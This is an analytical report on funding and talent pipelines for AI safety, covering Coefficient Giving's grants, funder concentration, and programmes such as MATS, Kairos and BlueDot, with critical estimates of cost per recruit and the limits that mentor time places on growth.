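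Dividing total spending by total growth avoids this double counting. McAleese's counts and growth rates imply that the field gains roughly 275 people a year. If the capacity-building team caused all of that growth, it paid about $550,000 for each person. If the field has 3,000 people and grows by a quarter each year, the cost falls to $200,000. These figures are very crude, because they include people who would have come anyway and grants that help people already in the field. Still, they suggest that to justify the spending, the average recruit must be worth a good deal more than the $150,000 minimum that advisers used in 2020. The team's own estimates of its respondents' value varied widely, with a few people far above the rest, so a handful of exceptional recruits could justify most of the spending.

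### Should more researchers become field-builders?

The surveys reasonably support the idea that deliberate efforts change careers. Bergal goes further, claiming that many of the people whom safety organisations only just hire would do more good in field-building, though she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two. Her confidence comes partly from her experience at Open Philanthropy. When she joined in 2021, she divided her time between technical grants and capacity-building, then moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She adds that the opportunities in technical grantmaking have since improved a lot. Comparing two kinds of grant also does not settle which job a particular person should take.

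Replaceability supports her view. Someone who only just gets a research job is almost by definition little better than the runner-up, so the employer loses little if that person goes elsewhere. But when nobody founds a useful organisation, there is no runner-up to take its place. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, took a similar view in 2026 when it announced a new fund for early-stage AI projects, arguing that the field has plenty of ways to develop people and far fewer ways to start organisations.

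The argument is weakest on ability. Bergal herself says that the work suits people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at communicating, and research jobs select for other traits. If a successful founder does ten times as much good as a marginal researcher, and a failed founder does none, founding is the better bet only for people with more than a one-in-ten chance of success. Even Redwood's Buck Shlegeris could not tell how many of the marginal hires had the ability, so the word "many" lacks support.

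Shlegeris viewed the record more favourably. He thinks efforts to get people to reason through the consequences of advanced AI have probably left the field much better off, and that anyone who advised against working on MATS in its early days turned out to be badly wrong. But he would not say whether MATS's approach or Redwood's had done more for technical research, only that MATS looked "at the very least competitive". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people do too little capacity-building, but would put more emphasis on having researchers do it alongside their research.

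Greenblatt's version seems to me the better supported of the two. In the stories Bergal collected, newcomers often changed direction after meeting someone already doing the work. If too many researchers left to run programmes, the programmes would have fewer mentors. Everyone who endorsed her argument also has some tie to the funder. Two are colleagues at Coefficient, and Redwood has received its grants.

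Many people who could do the work hesitate because it does not look like a real career. One commenter on Bergal's post proposed that Coefficient insure promising founders by guaranteeing them $2,000–5,000 a month for up to five years if they failed and could not find another decent job. The commenter expected this to cost little because most of them would find work within months.

Bergal concedes that the work has done some harm, and she counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, as a substantial negative. She thinks the good outweighs such cases, but she bases this on her overall impression of the work, which she does not set out in detail. She also argues that people should judge each programme separately, so that someone sceptical of one kind can still support another. This is sensible, but it also means that a favourable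 verdict on past work does little to justify any particular new programme.

### If little time is left

The commenter who objected that many newcomers will never catch up with AI systems expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. The longer recruits take to train, the more such a date would weaken the multiplier argument.

Short timelines weaken the multiplier from recruiting, and can eliminate it if recruits take too long to train. If human work on AI safety will matter for another three years and recruits need one year to become useful, each contributes for two years. Recruiting one person as able as yourself is then still worth two years of your own research. If recruits need three years, they contribute nothing.

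The evidence on training time is mixed. One commenter said that even some high-school students do useful work within a year. In the 2020 survey, people often seemed to take two to four years from first hearing about effective altruism to becoming involved enough for an adviser to notice them. But the survey's endpoint was more demanding, and its respondents, who had first heard of the ideas at 20 on average, had far fewer fellowships to speed them up. Training is probably faster now, but nobody has measured by how much. For a funder who took 2028 seriously, that figure would be more useful than another survey of what influenced people.

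The commenter who credited research with little of the field's effect thought most of the good comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and from building tools that could help countries or companies coordinate. The original objector replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, and that AI agents may soon take over managing other AI agents from people without some background in the subject.

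Short timelines could even favour some field-building. Another commenter expected much more money for AI safety soon, partly from donors at Anthropic, and thought that good projects and people would then be in short supply. These take time to develop, which is a reason to start now.

### More money than grantmakers

Coefficient Giving already has this problem. In spring 2026 it expected to recommend about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures that year, and more from other donors. It told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. The capacity-building team's $150 million in 2025 was less than $14 million per staff member. Coefficient says that when it hires one fewer person, the money usually sits in an account for another year. It often hires fewer people than it wants in a round, and that spring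 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

Searching for founders makes the shortage worse. A grantmaker who reads an application can give away a large sum fairly quickly, but one who works out what the field lacks, finds a founder and helps to set up the organisation spends far more time on each dollar granted.

One sceptic found this hard to believe. They had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn. The fund hires these grantmakers for a month or two, and they allocate millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgements. The sceptic could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. They argued that either quick grantmaking works, in which case Coefficient could do it too, or it does harm and the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop.

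Coefficient replied that an organisation can have room for more money without being a good place for Coefficient's next dollar. The organisation may want other donors, its extra plans may fall below Coefficient's standard, or it may be waiting for a review that nobody has time to do. The last reason restates the shortage of time for reviews. The second explains the shortage better, since Coefficient could spend faster by accepting weaker grants but prefers not to. Whether Coefficient is right depends on how much good the money would do a year later, and someone who expects transformative AI by 2028 should be more willing to lower the standard.

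Coefficient also says it has hired generalists straight from university who did very well. Another critic noted that the people it gave as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. If Coefficient finds few suitable candidates, it may be searching too narrowly.

Small projects fare worst when grantmakers are short of time. Coefficient's public AI safety grants in 2025 averaged nearly $1.8 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave Marius Hobbhahn the personal grant that helped him enter the field, had made over 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000. It closed in 2026. Its successor at EA Funds started with about $1 million and will mostly make grants under $150,000, on the theory that a first $25,000 often determines whether anyone tries an idea.

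### Dependence on one funder

An organisation that gets most of its money from Coefficient has few alternatives. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, proposes testing whether a funder has become too dominant by asking if anyone else could become a grantee's main supporter if it left. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) thinks that many of Coefficient's grantees fail this test. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars also runs a fund and an advisory business that could gain if donors spread their money, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly. Even so, grantees are quite likely to start asking that question without any pressure from the funder. CFAR drifted towards its donors' purpose in much the same way.

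Grantees can also lose funding when a funder changes its mind. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building grants on catastrophic risks tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell in 2023 to about twice the 2021 level. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several sub-causes, including research on whether digital minds could have moral value. Together these made up less than 5% of its annual giving, but a cut that is minor for the funder can remove most of a small organisation's income.

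Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, lost Open Philanthropy's support for all its other projects. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, said in the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) that people at or close to Open Philanthropy had discouraged him for years from working on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to let more donors give to such causes. He held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become. Another commenter did not find it odd that Open Philanthropy left Tallinn to pay for the systems that distributed his money. Habryka agreed that this was "not a crazy decision", but said the discouragement had done more damage than the refusal to fund the work.

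Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more donors, was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged the work, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time. He said that every grant used up some of his attention and reputation as well as his money. Research on digital minds, he said, encouraged people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on their makers. Habryka thought that people trying to control such minds had to ask whether they mattered morally. Both positions are defensible, but in a field with one main donor, that donor's view of what looks bad can determine whether a question gets studied.

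Politics raises the same difficulty. In his thread *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this should hardly affect anyone's plans, because other donors had millions available for such work and his team had found few good proposals. A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and that people on the right might not come forward if they expected a refusal. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure, especially for his own team. The shortage of good proposals could mean that few existed, or that people who expected a refusal did not apply.

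The same critic guessed that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz would lower an organisation's chances of a grant. Muehlhauser posted examples of staff and grantees criticising frontier AI companies, though a few of the examples turned out to be mistaken. They show that grantees feel free to criticise AI companies, which is valuable, but don't establish whether the same is true of criticising the donor.

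Coefficient Giving largely accepts the general criticism. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledges that it provides a large share of the field's funding and asks others to correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile. Many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. Coefficient has sometimes offered to match other donations. Because Good Ventures can't or won't make some grants, Coefficient says it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

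More funders would bring problems too. Lewars expects new foundations to poach experienced grantmakers, who are already scarce. A harmful project would also be more likely to find a backer, since only one funder needs to favour it. Lewars answers that this risk would be lower with a handful of large funders who consult each other than with a hundred acting alone, and that a single funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

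Funding is already becoming less concentrated. Rough estimates put Coefficient's share of spending by the main AI safety funders at about 70% in 2025 and a little over half in 2026, even though its own spending more than doubled. Donors' decisions may become independent more slowly, because Coefficient advises more than 20 of the other donors. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new system through which several donors can make grants. Its expected grants for that year totalled about $20 million, and Moskovitz was among its first backers.

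## MATS: a research fellowship and its limits

MATS is one of the largest grantees of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team and probably the best-known fellowship in AI safety. It places people who want to do safety research with an experienced researcher for about three months. It began in late 2021 as ML Alignment Theory Scholars, part of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and later became an independent non-profit. In 2026 MATS ran its first autumn cohort as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

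### How the fellowship works

The tenth cohort, in summer 2026, was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Fellows spent twelve weeks on a research project in Berkeley, in London or at home. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. Most mentors have research jobs elsewhere, such as at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, so MATS gives each fellow a research manager who helps keep the project moving.

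Fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which starts about two weeks after the main programme. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, roughly 80% of those who apply get one. About three-quarters of all fellows stay on, so the typical fellow gets nine to fifteen months of support, although people usually describe MATS as a three-month programme.

MATS has raised its stipend from $4,800 a month in summer 2023 to $6,400 a month for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Fellows in that cohort will also get $24,000 for computing over the twelve weeks. In a survey of early alumni, 30% said they would have come for no stipend. But the survey reached only people who had been able to come, and someone with children and a mortgage might never have applied, so it doesn't show that MATS could stop paying stipends.

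Applicants choose among seven broad tracks. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists empirical work on AI models, theory, policy and governance, strategy and forecasting, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. Each track contains several streams, each with its own research agenda and one or more mentors.

### How MATS chooses fellows

The fullest account of the summer 2026 selection is a website, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), which reads like an internal report for MATS staff. Its figures are provisional because it lists no author or publisher, though its count of about 120 offers fits the 120 fellows on MATS's own page.

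About 2,200 people applied. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest against written criteria. The top 600 or so could apply to particular streams, whose mentors ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 on a waiting list. Roughly one applicant in eighteen got an offer, or one in five of those who reached the mentors.

On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills such as communication 15%. MATS multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one. If two applicants both earn 80 out of 100 for research skills, one in AI safety and the other in a distant field, the first gets 40 points towards the total and the second gets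 24. To make up the difference, the second would need to score about 46 points higher on technical skills. MATS says it looks for people whom traditional pipelines overlook, but this rule makes it harder for them to get in.

Until 2026 each stream had reviewed its own applicants. Central review spared mentors from reading about 1,600 applications, but they still made the final choice. The site's data suggest a good reason for this, which is that mentors in different streams look for different things. Mentors in interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) favoured mathematics and research skill, while those in AI control (keeping a model safe even if nobody can trust it) favoured software engineering and soft skills, so no single score could suit both. Among applicants who reached the mentors, someone ranked by at least one stream had a higher central score than someone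 ranked by none about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mentors also have the most reason to choose carefully, because they will spend months with the fellows they pick.

Even so, predictions of who will do good work are not very accurate. Information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relationship with those ratings in any of three cohorts.

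The site recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight, but its evidence is weaker than it looks. Only people MATS admitted have ratings. Few of them had low test scores, and those who did presumably had other strengths that got them in. Both effects would hide any relationship between coding ability and research performance. To find out whether there is one, MATS would have to admit some people without regard to the test. The ratings are also crude, since mentors who thought well of a fellow tended to give high marks for everything.

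Applying takes a lot of work. One unsuccessful applicant for the winter 2026 cohort recorded spending 22 hours in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025): four on the general application, thirteen on applications to particular streams, two on the coding test and three on a work test. MATS said its autumn 2026 application would take one or two hours, which presumably covered only the first stage. If the 600 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026 spent 22 hours each and the other 1,600 spent two, they spent 16,400 hours in total, or more than eight years of full-time work. This estimate is weak because it relies on one person's log. Applicants can also reuse much of what they write, and the same person advised others to polish the MATS application because other fellowships ask similar questions.

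### What became of the fellows

In January 2026 MATS said it had trained 446 fellows. In another announcement from around that time, it gave a figure of over 500 researchers, perhaps because it included the cohort that was just starting. MATS's several published figures for how many alumni work in the field cover different groups.

| Date of figure | Alumni covered | Share working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
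| 2024 | 72 survey respondents from the first four cohorts | 78% |
| Spring 2026 | Everyone who finished before 2025 | 80% |
| Autumn 2026 | Everyone who finished before 2026 | 75% |

The 2024 figure of 78% comes from a MATS survey answered by 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents worked on AI safety, to 90%, if all of them did. The 78% also combines 49% who were working or interning on AI alignment or control with 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be valuable but is often a temporary arrangement between short grants. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt they would contribute anything.

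In its spring 2026 call for applications, MATS said its 80% figure covered people who had finished before 2025. The figure fell to 75% in the autumn, when MATS added those who finished in 2025. If the 2025 group made up a third of the new total, and the rate among earlier alumni was still 80%, then about 65% of the 2025 group were working in the field. This may only mean that recent fellows are still studying or looking for work, but it could also be an early sign that jobs are getting harder to find. MATS could settle the question by publishing the rate for each cohort.

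Chris Clay did an outside count for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, over 200 of them from MATS, and also got a figure of around 80%. People who stay in AI safety have more reason to mention a safety fellowship on their profile than people who leave, so this method would tend to give a high figure too. Clay used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who counted, and regards the results as a rough guide.

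Like any placement rates, these figures would overstate what MATS adds even if they were exact. MATS has not published a comparison with similar applicants it rejected, and people disagree about whether it should run one. Some alumni also take jobs at frontier AI companies, where it is harder to tell whether they reduce AI risk.

In the 2024 survey, 78% of alumni who had published alignment research said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Combining those two answers makes the result sound firmer than it is, since "possibly" is a very weak claim. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

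Fellows' research is also valuable whatever they do next. By autumn 2026 MATS counted more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations between them, up from about 7,400 citations in January. Some of this work would have appeared anyway, because fellows write papers with mentors who already had research programmes. But a fellowship that produces research during training depends less on its graduates' later work to justify itself than a course that only trains people.

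*Where do MATS alumni go?*, on the unsigned website, reports a newer alumni survey from 2025. It had 123 respondents, and the analysis covers 106 of them. According to the written summary, alumni most often named connections and a stronger CV as benefits, ahead of skills. But in the table beside it, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The summary is partly right if the last three are added together. The employment figures are less credible. They place all 18 respondents from the latest cohort at a frontier AI company and 94% of them at a safety organisation, which suggests that whoever prepared the table misread the answers. Readers can conclude little from the survey until MATS publishes it properly.

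Some alumni reported downsides in the 2024 survey. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their job. Another said that leaving to work on something unrelated had strained their relationship with their PhD supervisor. A third found the experience slightly negative overall, because it made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement in it. Unhappy alumni are probably less likely to answer a survey from the programme, so there may be more of them than these answers suggest.

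### Apollo Research and other new organisations

About 10% of fellows who finished MATS before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. The strongest example is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs that they are secretly pursuing goals of their own. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, has said that it would not exist without MATS, but a personal grant also helped him enter the field, so MATS does not deserve all the credit.

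Apollo now helps MATS in return. Hobbhahn has become a MATS mentor, and two groups at Apollo offered streams for the winter 2027 cohort. Most placements add one researcher to the field, but one that leads to a new organisation can also create jobs for other people and provide someone to supervise them, which seems to be what the field now lacks most.

### Too few people to supervise

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. He found that many able juniors were arriving, but organisations could not take them on because they had too few senior researchers to supervise them. Money did not solve this, because one person can supervise only so many juniors well. Organisations therefore chose people who could work alone from the start. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but could not get approval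 for more posts.

This helps explain why employers with hundreds of applicants leave posts open for months. A talented candidate may still need several hours a week of a senior person's time, and an employer who can't spare those hours may do better to keep waiting.

It also explains why employers care so much about references. The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with someone, or an endorsement from a colleague they knew, more than degrees, interviews or even publications. They found general academic references nearly useless because, as one complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship mentor can supply the kind of reference they trust.

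Even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who did well under close supervision. Some employers wanted longer assessments. Others proposed four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them try out four or five times as many people. Interviewees also suggested a standard written evaluation for every departing fellow, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. This would probably take the least extra work, because mentors have already observed their fellows.

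AI is making it harder for newcomers to be useful. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, but junior engineers often accept it, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Organisations interviewed a year ago expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and to put more weight on judgement about which research is worth doing. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so this may happen sooner.

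In late 2025 most technical teams wanted what Teichman calls iterators, people who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most also expected that within two years they would care more about connectors, who invent new lines of research. This shift would affect MATS because a fellow who joins a mentor's existing project gets good practice as an iterator but less as a connector.

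MATS chose the organisations in the study, and the finding that fellowships are a crucial route into jobs favours MATS, which runs one. Few interviewees worked on governance. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, though the broad types of role still seemed right to him. The shortage of supervisors is more believable than the forecasts, because managers were describing a problem they already had.

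### How mentor time limits growth

A small example with invented numbers shows how the limit works. Suppose a team has ten senior researchers who can each spend six hours a week on supervision, which makes 60 hours in all. A newcomer needs four hours a week in the first year, two in the second and none after that. If the team hires *n* newcomers every year, it needs 4*n* hours for the new arrivals and 2*n* for last year's, so

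4*n* + 2*n* = 60, and *n* = 10.

The team can take ten people a year whether 50 apply or 500, and more money for salaries would not change that. It can take more people only once some of the newcomers are good enough to supervise others.

Now suppose a fellowship has already taught them enough to halve their first-year supervision, from four hours a week to two, while the second year stays the same. The equation becomes 2*n* + 2*n* = 60, and the team can take fifteen. Good training would then increase the number of jobs, which the simple version of replaceability leaves out.

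But the fellowship needs mentors too, and they come from the same small group of senior people. If a mentor gives a fellow two hours a week for twelve weeks, the fellowship uses 24 hours. Each fellow who gets a job saves the employer two hours a week for a year, or about 100 hours. The fellowship saves senior time overall only if at least 24% of its fellows go on to such jobs. MATS would be well above this threshold on its published figures, but a programme that placed one fellow in ten would use more senior time than it saved. A six-month extension at the same pace would add 52 hours and raise the threshold to 76%, although this calculation doesn't count the useful research that fellows are also doing at that stage.

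People who run talent programmes expected research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. If the field has a net gain of about 275 people a year, as McAleese's figures imply, fellowships produce seven to nine graduates for each person it gains. If the field has 3,000 people and grows by a quarter each year, they produce about three. Both ratios overstate the competition for jobs, because some people attend several fellowships, others go back to a degree, and departures also open up posts. Even so, the field seems unlikely to be able to employ most of these people soon.

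The case for another research fellowship is therefore fairly weak if it would recruit the same kind of junior researcher and rely on the same mentors. The case is stronger if the fellowship would bring in mentors who were not supervising anyone, such as academics outside the field's usual circle, or train experienced researchers who could soon supervise others.

There are two arguments for expanding anyway. A larger pool lets employers pick better people, though the weak link between applications and later ratings suggests they would miss many of the best. Fellows also learn a lot from one another. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers had been the most valuable part of MATS or had added a significant portion of its value, and 72% said the same of their mentors. A programme short of mentors could still be worth attending, at least if those mentors had enough time for each fellow.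 The mentors alumni found less valuable generally had very little time for them or less mentoring experience.

### The shortage of generalists

Some field-builders think the field also lacks generalists. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, and the research centre Constellation set up a three-month residency in 2026 for generalists, by which they mean people who run programmes, manage teams, make grants or start organisations. The two organisations argued that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but did not claim that they matter more.

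The evidence comes mainly from employers' experience. An advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. One for a non-research job may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the main requirements. About seven fellowships train people for non-research work, and together they expected around 300 fellows in 2026. Aspiring researchers can follow the talent pipeline, but an aspiring programme manager typically runs a student group and then hopes to be hired.

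Clay had made a similar argument in August 2025, in *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, adding that employers tend to fill even non-research jobs with former researchers. This discourages generalists from trying and moves people with research training into work that may not suit them.

How scarce generalists are depends on what employers count as qualified. Employers usually require a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety, which experienced managers from other fields rarely have. Some employers may be too quick to reject such people. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than twenty years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees were too rigid for the field, although public health constantly requires decisions under uncertainty. One senior candidate interviewed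 for the same article went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

Defenders of these requirements reasonably answer that a finance director can do the job without knowing much about AI, but someone who chooses fellows or decides which projects to start needs to know what the field lacks. That is a good reason to teach experienced managers about AI safety, and employers could do some of the teaching after hiring them.

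### A track for founders and field-builders

In 2026, MATS opened a track for founders, field-builders and generalists in its autumn cohort. It argued in *Founding and Field-Building* that there are more promising ideas than "general managers" to carry them out, and that money is arriving faster than organisations can use it. For project ideas, MATS recommends several people to applicants, including Asya Bergal, who had urged more people to take up this work.

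Fellows on this track are supposed to build something instead of writing a paper. Those working with Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact spend the first week or two choosing a project and the rest of the programme carrying it out. Eleos, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems, wanted generalists to run events and help its staff. Halcyon, which funds and supports new organisations, offered a project matching thousands of people in its database with companies that might hire them. Applicants to one stream are expected to have either an impressive record outside AI safety, such as five years at a leading consultancy, or experience running a fellowship or similar programme within the field. This opens MATS to people who would have ranked near the bottom on a research score.

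The track has the same difficulty with mentors. The field is shortest of founders and chief executives, and mentoring takes time away from their own organisations. Erwan promises at least two half-hour meetings a week, and Eleos at least one hour. Halcyon schedules 45 minutes every other week, with extra meetings when needed. These commitments are small, and a fellow who took over part of a mentor's work could quickly save the mentor as much time.

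The autumn programme lasts ten weeks, which is not long to start an organisation. Hobbhahn and many other MATS founders came through a programme designed for research, and what they learned there about the field's problems may have helped them succeed. About 10% of earlier alumni became founders without a special track, so the new track has to produce founders at a much higher rate to justify its places. Its first fellows finished on 4 December 2026.

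## Kairos and BlueDot Impact: programmes for large numbers of newcomers

MATS admits about one in eighteen applicants and supports each fellow for months. Kairos and BlueDot Impact work with many more people at an earlier stage and give each of them far less help. Kairos mostly supports student groups and part-time research projects that other people lead, while BlueDot teaches its own courses. Both have grown several-fold in two years, helped by large grants from Coefficient Giving.

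### How Kairos came to support the student groups

Kairos started in mid-2024 by taking over two existing programmes, both described in its launch announcement. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) was already in its fifth round. It matches people early in their careers with an experienced researcher for a three-month online project that takes 5–20 hours a week. The Fieldbuilder Support Program had recently separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism. It gave students who ran AI safety groups a mentor, who spent three weeks helping them plan and usually stayed in touch for the rest of the semester.

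Open Philanthropy had funded student groups directly since 2022. At the end of 2024 it began to withdraw, and passed the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. It said that funding student groups well takes an unusual amount of staff attention, and that the Centre already mentored organisers and ran retreats for them. It kept the AI safety groups because there was no obvious successor. By July 2025 it thought Kairos was ready, so it closed the programme and handed most of those groups to Kairos. Open Philanthropy said it still considered the groups' work extremely valuable, which fits its own survey, where a quarter of respondents named a university group among their main influences.

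Before the handover, Open Philanthropy had also stopped paying undergraduates in the United States roughly $21–27 an hour to organise groups. It worried that students who were already presenting unusual ideas would have to defend their pay as well. One commenter replied that only students with other means could now afford to put in the hours, and asked for an exception based on financial need. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone objected that the funder was spending money less effectively to look frugal, and that organisers would struggle to explain this in a club about cost-effectiveness. Someone else answered that appearances matter when the organiser's job is to interest people in doing good.

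The objection about financial need seems more serious to me. Running a student group is a common way into jobs in the field, so unpaid organising favours people whose families can support them. Open Philanthropy kept stipends for graduate students, whose time it thought was worth more on average, but made no exception for poorer undergraduates.

The handover also left most groups with one obvious funder. According to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page, an organisation with full-time staff can still apply to Coefficient directly, but a student club that Kairos rejects has few other funders to approach. Kairos probably judges clubs better than a large foundation would, but the clubs now depend on it for funding, much as it depends on Coefficient.

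### What a student group receives

The Pathfinder programme replaced both the mentoring scheme and Open Philanthropy's funding. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, each group first gets $500, then a longer-term budget that the organisers draft with their mentor. They can spend the money on meals, room bookings and similar expenses. BERI, a separate non-profit, handles the money for groups that have no legal entity. It gives organisers a card with a spending limit instead of paying them personally, which simplifies their taxes.

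Organisers also have regular calls with an experienced mentor and can attend workshops and use a library of articles on running a group. Those who need only money can apply for it at any time of year. By autumn 2025 Kairos was supporting nearly 100 groups and had given them over $1.4 million in grants. The number of organisers in Pathfinder has grown from 15 a semester in Kairos's early days to more than 100.

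Until recently, Kairos waited for students to start groups and come to it. In 2026 it began to fund the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a team of former organisers who look for capable students at universities with no group and try to persuade them to start one. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group. The team believes that the others have potential founders who have never considered starting a group or don't know that help is available. Founding a group is also hard, because the founder has to speak in public and become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone, so the team offers advice and people who will do some of the organising.

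This is a reasonable idea, but founders who needed persuading may be more likely to quit than those who volunteered, so the number of groups still active after two years will matter more than the number founded.

SPAR has also grown. According to Kairos, it had 309 participants in 55 countries working on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or about four people per project. It expected to accept well over 500 participants a year later. At the same ratio, it would need about 130 projects, each with someone able to lead it. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support newer and less experienced mentors. That would ease the shortage of mentors, but some participants would then have supervisors with little experience.

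### Fifty million dollars and 80 jobs

Kairos (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* records an earlier grant of $886,285 from the same funder in October 2024. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and twelve by the time of the announcement, and it aimed to have eighteen by the end of the year.

The money will expand SPAR and the student groups, but much of it is for new work. Kairos has taken over the Global Challenges Project, which runs short residential workshops, and wants to add versions for mid-career people and people interested in biosecurity. It considers these workshops the best way it knows to get people who already understand AI safety to start working on it full time. It also plans an incubator for new organisations, a team to take up short-lived opportunities that nobody else is pursuing, and a shared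 database of promising candidates. The announcement gives no budget for any of these.

One commenter, while wishing Kairos luck, warned that an organisation that grows too fast can become impossible to steer. Another worried that Kairos was taking on too much and overestimating how clearly it could recognise success in so many areas. Kairos had partly anticipated these concerns by planning a separate team for each programme, an operations team and better governance. It calls the new projects bets and says it will change them if its assumptions prove wrong. Its ability to notice a failed bet depends on how it measures results, and its measurements so far have been quick and simple.

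Kairos's main evidence of past success is what it calls a "shallow retrospective". An AI agent went through the records of all past participants to find those who now had full-time jobs in AI safety. Staff then checked each result by hand and found around 80 people, counting only jobs at organisations they considered committed to the mission.

Kairos calls the count conservative, and it probably is, because the manual check would have removed people the agent wrongly included but not restored people it missed. Still, 80 is a modest share of participants. Kairos had trained more than 600 people by autumn 2025 and many more by the following September, so at most about 13% had found such jobs. Many of the rest were still students, or had only just finished.

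It is much less certain how many of the 80 owe their jobs to Kairos. Kairos attributes "a very large fraction" mainly to its own work, because it reaches people early, many of the 80 had been in no other AI safety programme, and surveys before and after its programmes support this view. These are sensible checks, but a record of programmes attended leaves out the influence of books, friends and news stories, and Kairos itself reports that recent events have made many more people interested in AI safety. It has published neither the fraction nor the survey results.

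At the past rate of about 40 jobs a year, the new funding of $25 million a year would come to $625,000 per job. To match the crude estimate for Coefficient's whole capacity-building team, $200,000–550,000 for each person the field gains, Kairos must add between 45 and 125 people a year who would not otherwise have joined. That seems achievable for an organisation growing this fast, but it is well above what the retrospective found, especially after subtracting those of the 80 who would have joined anyway. New organisations and a useful database could also justify part of the cost without adding to the count.

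### How quickly students become useful

The case for recruiting under short timelines depends on how long newcomers take to train. Kairos used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact. It now thinks they need five to nine months, and gives this as a main reason for putting more money into student groups. If only three useful years remain, cutting training from two years to seven months increases the time a recruit can contribute from one year to almost two and a half.

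The estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants. If Kairos judges promise partly by speed, the estimate is partly circular. A fast-growing programme will also tend to underestimate how long people take. Suppose half of successful participants need six months and the other half need two years. Among those who joined nine months ago, only the faster half will have succeeded so far, so success will appear to take six months. Kairos's participants are mostly recent, so its estimate may have this flaw. Following one early cohort for three years would show whether it does.

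### BlueDot's courses

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups that a few people at Cambridge started in 2021 because they wanted to work on AI safety and could not find a course. Its main courses are free, run online and take 25 to 40 hours. Participants work in groups of about eight with a trained facilitator. Each week, part-time participants read for two or three hours and meet for a two-hour discussion, usually for five weeks. The intensive version covers the same work in five days. Most people begin with a course on the strategic problems that highly capable AI would raise, then choose one on technical safety, governance or biosecurity.

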